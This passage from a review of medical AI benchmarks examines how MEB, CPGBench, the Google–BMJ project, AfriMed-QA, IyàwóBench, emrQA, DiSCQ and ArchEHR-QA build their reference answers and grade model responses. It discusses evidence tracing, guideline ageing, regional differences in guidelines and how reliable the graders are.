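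The paper doesn't report how many criteria failed the first check, so it is hard to judge how much the program contributed. It also doesn't report how often two clinicians would write the same criteria for a case or give them the same weight.

### Following one criterion to its source

One of MEB's laboratory cases concerns a patient with fatty liver disease, and the task is to judge the risk of fibrosis (scarring of the liver). Doctors often start with a score called FIB-4, which uses the patient's age, two liver enzymes (AST and ALT) and platelet count:

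FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

Suppose the patient is 58, with an AST of 62, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 180. FIB-4 is then (58 × 62) / (180 × 7), or about 2.85. For this invented patient, the chain behind one criterion might look like this:

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The answer says that the patient is at high risk of advanced fibrosis |
| Medical claim | In adults with fatty liver disease, a FIB-4 above 2.67 indicates a high risk of advanced fibrosis |
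| Evidence record | The guideline's issuer and version, the patients it covers, the test and the threshold |
| Source text | The sentence in the guideline that gives the threshold |

A tester who disagrees with a score can check whether the criterion overstates the claim or the guideline doesn't apply to the patient. For example, the usual FIB-4 cut-off for low risk is 1.3, but many guidelines raise it to 2.0 for people over 65. A score of 1.6 therefore calls for further tests in a 50-year-old but not in a 70-year-old. A criterion that cited the right guideline but ignored the patient's age would penalise a correct answer. MEB's clinicians had to confirm that the evidence fitted each case rather than rely on a guideline's name.

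Only criteria that state a medical claim need a chain. The paper doesn't say how many of the 6,411 do.

### What an evidence record contains

Each record includes the following fields where they apply:

- the document: issuing organisation, title, year, version and the supporting passage;
- where and to whom it applies: target population, clinical state and region;
- the measurement: test or variable, specimen, laboratory method, unit and normal range;
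- the advice: threshold or condition, and recommendation;
- the certainty of the evidence, as the source reports it.

MEB stores the strength of each recommendation separately from the rank of its source. The clinicians also matched the wording of each criterion to the certainty of the evidence, so a criterion that says "suggestive of" is different from one that says "diagnostic of". MedEvidence's five possible answers don't preserve such differences.

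These fields cover more of Kell and colleagues' six criteria than any dataset described so far. The main omission is conflict between guidelines. Experts compared conflicting guidelines and decided what to score, which gives a clear reference answer, but no field records the conflict, so a system gets no credit for reporting it. The region field shows where a document applies, which matters when national guidelines differ, but it doesn't show whether the patient's hospital has the recommended test.

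### What the source tiers measure

The evidence comes from a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents. Zhao and colleagues excluded unvetted web pages and sorted the rest into three tiers.

| Tier | Documents |
|---|---|
| A | Current national or international evidence-based guidelines, and regulators' safety documents |
| B | Peer-reviewed consensus statements from professional bodies |
| C | Current authoritative textbooks, and procedures that an institution has validated |

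Tier A takes priority. Systematic reviews and single trials don't appear in any tier, so new research seems to count only once a guideline includes it.

Zhao and colleagues say that the tiers are informed by established methods for rating evidence and guidelines but are not a validated grading system. A tier describes a type of document, and one document can contain both well-supported and poorly supported claims.

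For example, a guideline from American endocrinologists recommends FIB-4 as the first non-invasive test for fibrosis, according to *Risk stratification of MASLD/MASH in type 2 diabetes*. That guideline would presumably be in tier A, so two criteria that cite it would both carry an A. One might reward an answer for saying that a low FIB-4 makes advanced fibrosis unlikely, and the other for saying that a high FIB-4 means the patient has at least "significant" fibrosis, an earlier stage at which new drugs become an option.

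The second claim is much weaker. *Limitations of Guideline‐Recommended Risk Stratification in Identifying MASLD Patients* compared FIB-4 with liver biopsies from 458 patients. For significant fibrosis, the false-positive rate was 43% and the false-negative rate was 26%. People who have biopsies may differ from those in a general clinic, so the rates could differ there. But the study is still a good reason to trust the second claim less than the first, and the tier can't show that difference.

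A source's tier can also differ from the certainty of a particular claim in it. A textbook's statement that insulin lowers blood sugar is tier C but beyond doubt, and a tier A guideline may include advice based only on its panel's opinion.

The certainty field can capture these differences, but only if the source rates each claim. Many authoritative documents don't cite a study for every claim. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split 50 entries from the World Health Organization's tumour classification into 5,133 claims, and only 2,203 (43%) had a citation. The others may be definitions or common knowledge. Still, a reader who followed MEB's chain to entries like these would often be unable to trace a claim any further.

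### How ten models scored

MEB's main measure is the Evidence Trace Score:

score = points earned on questions with no safety-critical error / all points available

Suppose two questions are worth 10 points each. A system earns 6 points on the first and 8 on the second, but its second answer misquotes a laboratory result, which counts as a safety-critical error. It loses all 8 points for that answer and scores 6/20, or 0.30.

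| Model | Standardised scenarios | Real-world scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.363 | 0.447 |
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 0.374 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.345 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.374 | 0.313 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August) | 0.318 | 0.253 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 0.378 | 0.226 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.213 |
| Spark X2 | 0.292 | 0.182 |

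Every model answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 multiple-choice questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model that can recall a guideline won't necessarily use it properly for a patient.

The scores support that conclusion but probably exaggerate the gap. In the laboratory cases, 734 of the 2,277 criteria that earn points require the answer to state a rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline. Models earned an average of 16.5% of these points, compared with 36.6% of the points for applying the evidence to the patient. The prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, so some answers that missed the points for rules and sources may have been medically correct.

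Models earned only 16.0% of the points for recommending next steps, and missing citations can't explain that result. But no physicians answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether a competent doctor would have listed most of those steps. Longer answers also tend to score higher. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for briefer or more detailed answers, scores were about 0.058 higher for each extra 1,000 characters.

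The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a specialised tool can beat general models, but not the NYU study, which found the opposite. The support is weak because OpenEvidence was tested through its website, under different conditions from the other models, and no Claude or Gemini model was tested.

The model that helped check the criteria, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the answers. To test it as a grader, three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria made 1,296 judgements on one model's answers to 159 laboratory cases. The grader's kappa against their majority judgement was 0.86. When Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to break ties, kappa averaged 0.81. It was above 0.9 for calculations but only 0.48 to 0.69 for whether an answer had applied the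 evidence correctly. The scores are therefore least reliable for one of the main skills MEB was built to test. Nobody checked the grader on the standardised scenarios, which account for almost half the points.

### Two ways to automate more of the work

Writing thousands of criteria by hand takes a lot of clinicians' time. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project in which a model writes the test cases. The project starts from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with an article, or monograph, on each condition. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* produces 440 questions from Chinese diabetes guidelines.

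| | MEB | Google and BMJ | Diabetes questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,536 questions | 3,200 cases | 440 questions |
| Automated | Checking evidence, grading | Extracting advice, writing and checking cases, grading | Extracting facts, most of the grading |
| Experts' role | Write criteria and confirm the evidence | Rate AI plans for 200 cases | Refine and review every question, rate answers to 100 |
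| Source of each answer | A passage | A monograph | One or more numbered passages |

In the Google project, Gemini 3 Flash turned each monograph into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications, and a tree of treatment decisions. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an unstable patient needs an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable one gets drugs to control the heart rate and prevent clots. The model then wrote patient cases for each branch and checked them against the monograph, retrying failed cases up to five times. The team drew the main test from the resulting 32,621 cases. Cases from different branches can show whether a system's answer changes with the patient, which RealMedQA can't do.

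But specialists didn't review the cases individually. Nine primary care physicians rated AI-written plans for 200 of them, and Bergamaschi and colleagues used the ratings to calibrate an automatic grader. The grader matched the physicians' ratings on a four-point scale 89% of the time. A grader that always gave the top rating would have matched 79% of the time, because physicians gave that rating to 158 of the 200 plans. Kappa, calculated from the paper's table of ratings, is about 0.67. The grader gave the top rating to 13 of the 42 plans that physicians had rated lower. These figures may make the grader look more accurate than it is, since the physicians saw an earlier version of the grader's rating before giving their own, and the team adjusted the grader using the same 200 cases.

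The project includes the human comparison that MEB lacks. The physicians, working without AI, wrote plans that fully met the guidance in 50.5% of the 200 cases. Many of these were hospital or specialist cases, and doctors usually write shorter notes than a grader using a checklist would want. The result suggests that a low score on a detailed rubric isn't necessarily low compared with how physicians would score.

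The diabetes project links its questions more closely to the source. Language models extracted facts from guideline passages, and the team built questions from those facts and recorded the passage numbers. One question is "Which drugs should patients with hyperuricemia use with caution?" (Hyperuricemia means high uric acid in the blood.) The extracted facts name diuretics and a type of lipid-lowering drug, and link to three passages. One of these passages separates drugs to use with caution in hyperuricemia from those to avoid in gout, but the extracted facts omit this distinction.

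Such losses matter because models often make mistakes when extracting facts. Experts labelled a sample of 1,888 facts that models had extracted from the 2024 edition of the national diabetes guideline, and found 859 wrong. In 57 cases, the model had dropped a condition, such as the stage of disease, and turned limited advice into a general rule. The paper doesn't report how often the experts agreed. Clinicians reviewed all 440 questions for clear wording and consistent answers, which might not reveal a missing condition, but they could find it by looking up the numbered passage.

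### How quickly the sources go out of date

BMJ updates its monographs continuously. Between December 2025 and September 2026, it revised 283 of the 354 US monographs in Google's collection. In 140 of the revised monographs, or 40% of all 354, Gemini 3.8 Flash found at least one change that would alter care. The share of individual recommendations that changed is probably much smaller.

A single guideline change can reverse a reference answer. In one of the project's cases, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Under the older American guideline, doctors would start drugs at a risk of 10%, so they would have advised him only to change his lifestyle. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he should now get medication as well.

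National guidelines usually change more slowly. *Updated recommendations* found a median of 7.2 years between versions of nine NICE guidelines, but their advice may become outdated sooner. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* found that 25 of 113 recommendations sampled from four Spanish guidelines potentially needed an update after four to five years, or roughly 5% a year. If MEB's criteria aged at the same rate, up to about 300 would need review each year.

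MEB's version field should make those criteria easy to find, although Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this on a revised guideline. The record would be more useful if it also included a separate date for each recommendation and the reason it changed. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) did this at NICE in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, separating major changes in the evidence from minor updates.

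Google's method makes it easy to write new cases whenever a monograph changes, but nobody has checked its grader against physicians' judgments on the update cases. The diabetes project can also add new guidelines without starting again, but when it added the 2024 edition, it kept the earlier passages in the same searchable library. A passage number therefore shows where an answer came from, but not whether the advice is still current.

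Models have the same problem with old advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 questions on which the conclusions of systematic reviews had changed, and found that eight models did better on the older answers. A model's training cutoff is only part of the reason. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy falls for more recent guidelines and suggests that training data cites older ones more often. On Google's update cases, web search raised the share of fully acceptable answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. Supplying the revised monograph raised it by 15 points, while supplying the outdated one made every model worse.

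To detect outdated answers, a dataset should keep the old recommendation alongside the new one. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) uses such pairs to test models, giving them the old recommendation with the new evidence, the old recommendation alone, or neither. Searching better sources would help a model that gives the old answer only when it lacks the new evidence, but not one that still gives the old answer when shown that evidence.

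## CPGBench: guidelines that differ by country and region

Two up-to-date guidelines can give different advice, because national panels read much the same research but write for different health systems. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. To find the patients most likely to break a bone, the American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator with about ten variables, while the guideline for German-speaking countries uses a tool that adds about 50 variables to bone density, age and sex. Some patients will presumably qualify for treatment under one guideline but not the other.

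The right answer can also depend on other local conditions. *Rubricon* (2026) reproduces a question from HealthBench in which someone asks whether the anaesthetic lidocaine is available in their village in rural Nigeria. The answer depends on what the nearest clinic or pharmacy has in stock, which no guideline can settle. Local resistance can change the choice of antibiotic, as in the urinary infection example, and a recommended test is no use if the clinician can't order it, as with the bone scans, or if the patient can't pay for it. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) note in *AfriMed-QA* that African cancer patients typically seek care much later in their illness than those in Western countries, which affects what a doctor should do at the first visit.

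### From guidelines to conversations

CPGBench covers more national guidelines than any other dataset described here. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) present it in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They downloaded 6,115 documents in English, German and Chinese from health departments, medical societies and other official sites. GPT-4o removed position papers and other weaker documents, which left 4,792, and the team kept the 3,418 published since 2015. GPT-4o then extracted 32,155 recommendations. Each record includes the patients the recommendation applies to, the action, the goal, the date, the issuing body, the country and, where stated, the strength and evidence level.

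Five countries supply 88% of the recommendations: Canada (22.3%), the UK (21.7%), Germany (19.2%), the US (13.3%) and Australia (11.9%). The rest come from Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, the World Health Organization (WHO) and a European society for gut disorders. No low-income country contributes its own guidelines.

DeepSeek-R1 turned each recommendation into a conversation in which a doctor gives the recommended advice to a patient. It received the name of the country and an instruction to fit the advice to the local health system. It also tagged the sentence where the doctor first applied the recommendation. Tan and colleagues used each conversation for two tests:

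- Detection: the system reads the whole conversation, without the tag, and lists the guideline recommendations in it and the titles of the guidelines they come from.
- Adherence: the conversation stops just before the doctor gives the advice, and the system writes the next reply.

Suppose the recommendation is a yearly flu vaccine. In the detection test, the doctor has already told the patient to get one, and the system only has to identify that advice. In the adherence test, the system has to recommend the vaccine on its own. In both tests, GPT-4o judges whether the system's output contains the recommendation.

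| Model | Recommendation detected | Guideline title named | Recommendation followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

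These models came out between April 2024 and August 2025, so the scores say little about today's best systems.

Tan and colleagues see a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But the conversation used in the detection test already contains the answer, so a high score may reflect careful reading more than knowledge. The test also doesn't penalize extra items, so a system could do well by listing every piece of advice in the conversation. Naming the guideline does require knowledge, and even GPT-5 failed to do so more than two-thirds of the time.

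The adherence scores can be too low or too high. A system that asked another question before giving advice, as a good doctor might, would usually fail. When a guideline advises against something, the judge's instructions allow a reply to pass simply for not recommending it. The judge could also accept vague answers. One guideline recommended tebentafusp, a drug for a rare eye cancer, and GPT-4o passed after mentioning "immunotherapy" as a possible option.

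### What the clinicians checked

Fifty-six clinicians reviewed 1,500 of the conversations. Tan and colleagues report that over 99% were suitable for the two tests, but this includes conversations that got only half marks. In every region, over 92% got full marks for whether the shortened conversation led naturally to the recommendation. Judging each conversation as a whole, the clinicians found nothing clinically questionable in only 44.3%. Most of the others had minor faults, such as the doctor saying too little about a treatment's risks.

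Clinicians and medical students also checked the judge's scores on 600 responses for each test. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 for detecting recommendations and 0.70 for following them, but Tan and colleagues calculated it only from responses that people had rated as a clear pass or fail. In each test, people gave half marks to more than 40% of the responses. The judge could only pass or fail a response, and in the adherence test it failed 57% of these borderline responses and passed 43%. A slightly stricter or more lenient judge could therefore change the scores in the table considerably.

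Nobody checked whether the conversations suited the countries they were set in. All 56 clinicians were licensed in China, read the conversations in Chinese translation, and were asked to assess the clinical logic rather than the cultural fit. For example, they could spot a dangerous dose in a conversation set in Canada, but they weren't asked whether a Canadian doctor would have offered that treatment.

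### Whether CPGBench tests locality

Every model detected more than half of the recommendations from every region, but followed fewer than it detected. Most models were best at naming guidelines from the UK, the US and the WHO. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from the European gut society. GPT-5 was better than the DeepSeek and Qwen models at naming guidelines from most regions, but not from mainland China, where DeepSeek and Qwen were developed.

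The causes of these differences between regions are hard to identify because their guidelines cover different areas of medicine. Of the WHO's recommendations, 45% concern preventive medicine, the field in which models follow guidelines best. Most of Australia's concern internal medicine. A low score for one country could therefore reflect harder subjects, less familiar documents or a different language, rather than gaps in a model's knowledge of local practice.

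The main obstacle is that each recommendation has only one conversation, set in one country. Much medical advice is the same everywhere, so a system can often answer correctly without information about where the patient lives. When the advice is specific to one country, the system needs that information, but the adherence test gives it only the unfinished conversation, in which the patient may have mentioned the NHS or given no clue to the country.

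The language of a question is a poor guide to which country's guidelines apply. Four English-speaking countries supply 69% of the recommendations, so a question in English could come from any of them. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires.

The country field in CPGBench shows where a recommendation came from, but not whether the answer would change elsewhere. Researchers could add that information by matching recommendations on the same problem from different countries and recording where they disagree. With 32,155 recommendations to compare, they would probably find many disagreements. They would first have to rebuild the dataset, because most of the issuing bodies restrict redistribution. Tan and colleagues list the websites they used and plan to release their code, but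 not the data.

### One patient in two countries

Google's project with BMJ comes much closer to testing whether a system's answers fit the region. BMJ publishes separate US and International editions of some monographs. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the two editions for 82 topics and pick out differences that matter, such as a different first-choice drug or diagnostic threshold. The model turned these into 731 patient cases, each with a reference answer for each edition.

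One case is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who might be offered a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 4.5%. American guidelines recommend a moderate-intensity statin for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, whatever their risk. In England, NICE recommends calculating the risk first and routinely offering a statin if it is 10% or more. The table adds an invented second patient for whom the answer should be the same in both countries.

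| Question: should this patient with type 2 diabetes start a statin? | Clinician in the US | Clinician in England |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 46, ten-year risk 4.5% | Yes, at moderate intensity | Not routinely |
| Man aged 62, ten-year risk 20% | Yes | Yes |

A system that ignores the country will get one of the answers about the woman wrong. The man's case is included to detect a system that changes its advice every time the country changes. As with the bone scans, the record should also name the deciding fact, which here is the treatment threshold.

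In this pair, "not routinely" differs from "no" because NICE allows a statin below 10% if an informed patient wants one. The QRISK3 score also suggests that the patient is British, which could confuse a system told that she is American. A builder could replace the score with her blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, but then a wrong answer might just be a mistake in calculating her risk. A version that leaves out the country would be worth adding, to test whether the system asks for it or explains that the answer depends on it.

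Seven Gemini models, told which region to answer for, scored on average 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions than on the international ones. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and barely affected the US scores. Supplying the full monograph for the right region raised the international scores by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and the US scores to 82.4%. These figures imply that, without web search or the monograph, the models averaged about 58% on the international versions and 69% on the US ones.

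These averages don't show how often a model got both halves of a pair right. A model that scored 58% on one half and 69% on the other could have got both right in anywhere from 27% to 58% of pairs. A test of whether models adapt their answers to location should report that figure, because a system that always gives the American answer can get every US version right without using the location at all.

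Some answers to international cases included local details, such as mentioning the NHS or telling the patient to call 999, but applied American thresholds. In *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), many models told to answer in an Australian context still referred to American institutions and crisis lines. A grader that looked for local vocabulary would catch the American references but miss the American thresholds, which are more likely to lead to the wrong treatment.

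The "International" edition draws on guidelines from several countries, including the US, so it doesn't represent practice in any one place. Both editions mainly reflect wealthy health systems. Nobody has checked the automatic grader against physicians on the paired cases, and BMJ's licence prevents the cases from being released.

People disagree about whether answers should vary. Most multilingual medical datasets are translations that keep the original reference answers, and their builders count any difference between languages as a mistake. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US about whether answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to culture. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. The survey asked about language and culture, but the case for two answers to the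 statin question is stronger because the two health systems have published different rules.

Grading against a single reference answer can also penalise good local advice. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot for women in India in which dietary advice lost marks under HealthBench's criteria because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the US. Advice on breastfeeding was rejected because it didn't mention American federal law.

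### Datasets from African medical schools and clinics

AfriMed-QA collects its questions from African contributors instead of translating existing ones. It has 15,275 questions in English from 621 people in 16 countries, including clinicians and students at more than 60 medical schools. About 4,000 are multiple-choice, 1,236 require short written answers, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. Olatunji and colleagues told the clinicians to use African sources, not American exam material, and accepted at most 300 questions per contributor. Even so, over 60% of the expert multiple-choice questions came from West Africa.

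GPT-4o did best of the 30 models that Olatunji and colleagues tested. It answered 79% of the expert multiple-choice questions correctly, almost nine points below its score on MedQA. The need for local knowledge may explain some of that gap, but the questions could also be harder or have less reliable answers. Scores also differed between countries, and the researchers suggest that this may be because South Africa supplied many questions on paediatrics, while Nigeria supplied more on pathology and obstetrics.

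The dataset records country mainly to show where a question came from. In one sample question, a woman with HIV has muscle weakness. The correct diagnosis is polymyositis, a disease that inflames the muscles, and it would be the same in London. Even when a question names a place, the answer may not depend on where the doctor works. A patient who has recently travelled to Uganda, for example, needs the same diagnosis in any country. Models did better on questions that named African places than on those that didn't, possibly because trainees wrote most of the questions with place names.

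AfriMed-QA has something close to a locality label. For a sample of questions, clinicians rated from 1 to 5 whether local African expertise was required. These ratings could help a builder find questions worth pairing, but they don't identify the local fact or give the answer that would be right elsewhere.

The correct answers in Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues' *IyàwóBench* (2026) do depend on where the patient is seen. *IyàwóBench* has 200 invented cases of fever, based on statistics from 1,200 visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. The system must decide whether to treat the patient at the centre, refer them the same day or refer them within an hour. The prompt names WHO and Nigerian guidelines. A patient with severe pneumonia needs an urgent referral because the centre can't provide hospital care, whereas a hospital doctor would start treatment. But every case is set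 in a health centre, so the dataset can't test whether a system would change its answer for a patient in hospital.

The scores need even more caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy, at 67.5%. All six models scored 100% for safety, meaning they never chose to treat an emergency at the centre, but two of them almost never gave an answer the scoring program could read. Half of the cases are emergencies, so a system that always chose urgent referral would score 100% for safety and 50% for accuracy, which is more accurate than four of the six models. One author, who founded the company behind a clinical tool that runs on Claude Sonnet, assigned all the correct answers without a panel of physicians.

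### Local resistance data and hospital formularies

National guidelines are published, but hospitals often don't release the data they collect on antibiotic resistance. Many hospitals produce an antibiogram, a table showing what share of each type of bacteria each antibiotic works against, and update it about once a year. The format of these tables varies between hospitals, and many are kept on internal networks. National averages are easier to find but can hide large differences between towns.

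The number of samples can also be too small to settle a decision. Laboratories commonly report results for a type of bacteria only if they have tested at least 30 samples. If an antibiotic works against 24 of 30, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. American guidance on bladder infections has long advised against the common drug combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole where more than 20% of the bacteria resist it. This hospital couldn't tell whether its resistance rate was above 20%. Pooling several years of samples would narrow the range, but the older results might no longer apply.

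The samples aren't typical either. Doctors treat many simple bladder infections without sending a sample to the laboratory, and are more likely to send one when treatment has failed. The table can therefore overstate how likely the next patient's infection is to be resistant. Many small clinics have no laboratory to culture bacteria. The case records in IyàwóBench include a malaria test but no bacterial culture.

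A drug on a formulary, the list of drugs a hospital or insurer has approved, may still be out of stock. Shortages can change what is available within days, and new contracts can change which drug is cheapest. In the US, insurers have their own lists, so two patients with the same condition at the same clinic may need different prescriptions. A dataset builder would need regular updates from each hospital and insurer, some of which have commercial reasons not to share prices.

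A builder can avoid most of this by putting the local facts in the question. In one version, 8% of the relevant bacteria at the clinician's hospital might resist trimethoprim, and in the other, 35%. If the question is whether trimethoprim is a reasonable first choice, the answer should change from yes to no. The figures can be invented if they are realistic, and they won't go out of date because they are part of the question. Such questions test whether a system uses local data, but not whether it can find them.

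A benchmark should also test whether a system notices when the reference data it is given are wrong for the patient. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models the monograph for the wrong region, scores fell sharply on both the US and international cases. Another version of the trimethoprim question could attach a table that is five years old or comes from a hospital in another city, and give credit only to a system that points this out.

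## emrQA, DiSCQ and later datasets: questions about individual patients

A dataset builder can write facts about the patient into a question, as well as local facts. A clinician first has to find those facts in a record that may contain hundreds of notes. *Learning to Ask Like a Physician* (Lehman, Lialin et al., 2022) cites an earlier finding that physicians took an average of 8.3 minutes to answer one question from a record, even after training in how to search it.

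Answering questions about a patient takes more than finding facts in the record. *Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) reproduces a note about a patient who went home on two blood pressure drugs, hydrochlorothiazide and atenolol. A clinician might ask what dose of hydrochlorothiazide the patient takes, and anyone can check the answer in the note, which gives 25 mg daily. She might also ask whether the patient should stay on the drug. Hydrochlorothiazide can lower blood sodium and trigger gout, so the answer depends on recent test results, the patient's history and a guideline. The note shows what an earlier doctor chose, but that choice may have been wrong, and a system that repeats it would then be wrong too.

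Most datasets built from patient records test only the first kind of question. Kell and colleagues' 2021 criteria cover only the second kind, but a system needs the facts in a patient's record to answer such questions for that patient.

### emrQA

In *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*, Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2023) reviewed 25 papers that presented record-based datasets. The most widely used was emrQA, from 2018, with 455,837 question-answer pairs. Nobody wrote that many questions by hand. Its builders, Pampari and colleagues, reused notes in which experts had already labelled drugs, doses and diagnoses for a series of research competitions now called n2c2. They then proceeded as follows:

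1. Take an expert's question template, such as "What is the dosage of [medication]?"
2. Find a label that links a drug to a dose, such as nitroglycerin and 40 mg.
3. Put the drug into the template to make the question.
4. Use the dose as the answer, with the line of the note around it as evidence.

Yue and colleagues examined two parts of emrQA that make up most of the dataset, one on medication and one on relations between problems, tests and treatments. Two experts rated 50 answers from each part and marked the correct answers themselves. Only 26% of the medication answers matched the experts' exactly, compared with 92% in the other part. emrQA copies whole lines as answers, but many notes in the medication part break sentences across lines. One answer should have been "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but it omitted the first four words and included an unrelated remark that the patient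 had no fever.

The questions were also easy. In 96% of the medication sample and all of the other sample, the answer contained the key phrase from the question, so a program could find the answer by matching words. Training a model on 20% of the medication questions, or 5% of the other questions, worked about as well as training it on all of them. The best emrQA-trained model performed 40% worse on new questions that medical experts wrote about notes from a different hospital database.

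### DiSCQ

Lehman and colleagues built DiSCQ to collect questions that a doctor might really ask. Ten medical experts, ranging from senior students to practising physicians, read 114 discharge summaries as if they were taking over each patient's care. They wrote down whatever they wanted to know and marked the words that had prompted each question, called the trigger. For example, the word "hypothyroidism" led one expert to write "Maintenance medications?" DiSCQ has 2,029 questions. In a sample of 100, only 22 fitted an emrQA template.

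The trigger is useful because it shows why somebody asked a question, but experts rarely chose the same triggers. About half the summaries had two readers, whose agreement on triggers, measured by kappa, was 0.08. That figure exaggerates the disagreement because it compares the exact words marked. For example, one reader marked a high blood pressure reading and another marked the word "Hypertension", but both asked about the patient's normal blood pressure.

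DiSCQ has no reference answers, so it can show what clinicians want from a record but can't score a system's replies. The experts could also ask things the record might not answer. A physician on the team judged where to look for the answers to 100 of the questions:

| Where the physician would look | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Written notes | 56% |
| Structured data, such as tables of test results | 20% |
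| Both | 21% |
| Sources outside the record | 3% |

A dataset's questions depend heavily on what its writers were reading when they wrote them. The experts were reading a summary of somebody else's patient, which naturally raises questions about what happened, whereas OpenEvidence's users mostly ask what to do next. The experts' questions therefore don't show that doctors seldom need published evidence.

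### ArchEHR-QA

ArchEHR-QA includes answers, which DiSCQ lacks, but its questions come from patients and their families. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) describe its 134 cases in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*. No public collection contained both patients' questions and their records, so they matched posts from a health forum to other people's hospital notes.

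They selected posts that mentioned settings such as an emergency room or intensive care, and used a program to retrieve the ten most similar discharge summaries for each. The two of them read the summaries and kept only those that could answer the post, making small changes to the post where necessary, such as replacing "mother" with "father". They then worked with a licensed clinician to rewrite each post as a short question. One relative described a 59-year-old father's emergency surgery for an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and asked "why did they do this surgery?????" The clinician's version was "Why did they perform the emergency salvage repair on him?"

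The researchers labelled every sentence in the note as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. An average excerpt has about 26 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. Licensed clinicians reviewed the labels and wrote answers of about 75 words that cite sentences from the note. Demner-Fushman, a physician, then reviewed the labels and answers.

The clinicians kept 77% of the original labels, and Demner-Fushman kept 85% of the clinicians' labels. Each reviewer started from somebody else's labels, so two people working separately would probably agree less often. The most common change in both rounds was from essential to supplementary, which matters because the main score counts only essential sentences.

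Even a cited answer can contain weak reasoning. In the aneurysm case, the clinician correctly explained that the artery had ruptured, then added that surgery was "absolutely necessary because the patient arrested twice during the operation". The note does mention two cardiac arrests, which show how ill the patient was, but an event during an operation can't be the reason for starting it.

#### How systems scored

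Each system writes an answer and cites sentences from the note. Its citation score, called F1, combines precision (the share of cited sentences that are essential) with recall (the share of essential sentences that it cites):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama 4, the best of the three models in the original paper, had a precision of 56.9% and a recall of 47.6%, so its F1 was 51.8%. It got 32.7% on a second score, which averages six measures of how closely the answer's text resembles a reference text. The mean of the two scores was 42.3%.

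Neither score directly measures whether an answer is true. Soni and Demner-Fushman found answers that cited the right sentence but misreported it. One model correctly wrote that a patient had received antibiotics for pneumonia, but attributed the decision to "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels", which an X-ray can't measure.

In 2025 the researchers ran a competition on 100 test cases, which drew 75 systems from 29 teams. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives two sets of results. The first used preliminary sentence labels and compared each answer's text with the question and the note's essential sentences. The second used the final labels and compared the text with the clinicians' answers.

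| Team | Overall place | Citation score | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 1st, then 19th | 58.6, then 52.8 | 48.8, then 15.4 |
| LAMAR | 4th, then 1st | 56.9, then 58.8 | 41.4, then 35.0 |
| FK | 13th, then 2nd | 48.6, then 57.3 | 33.8, then 35.9 |

FK rose in the ranking mainly because the labels changed, and DMIS Lab fell mainly because the reference text changed. Scoring answers by their similarity to the note rewards copying. In the original paper, a simple program that copied the sentences most similar to the question beat every language model on text score when the reference was the note, but not when it was a clinician's answer. Rankings that depend this much on the choice of labels and reference text are weak evidence of which system a patient or doctor should use.

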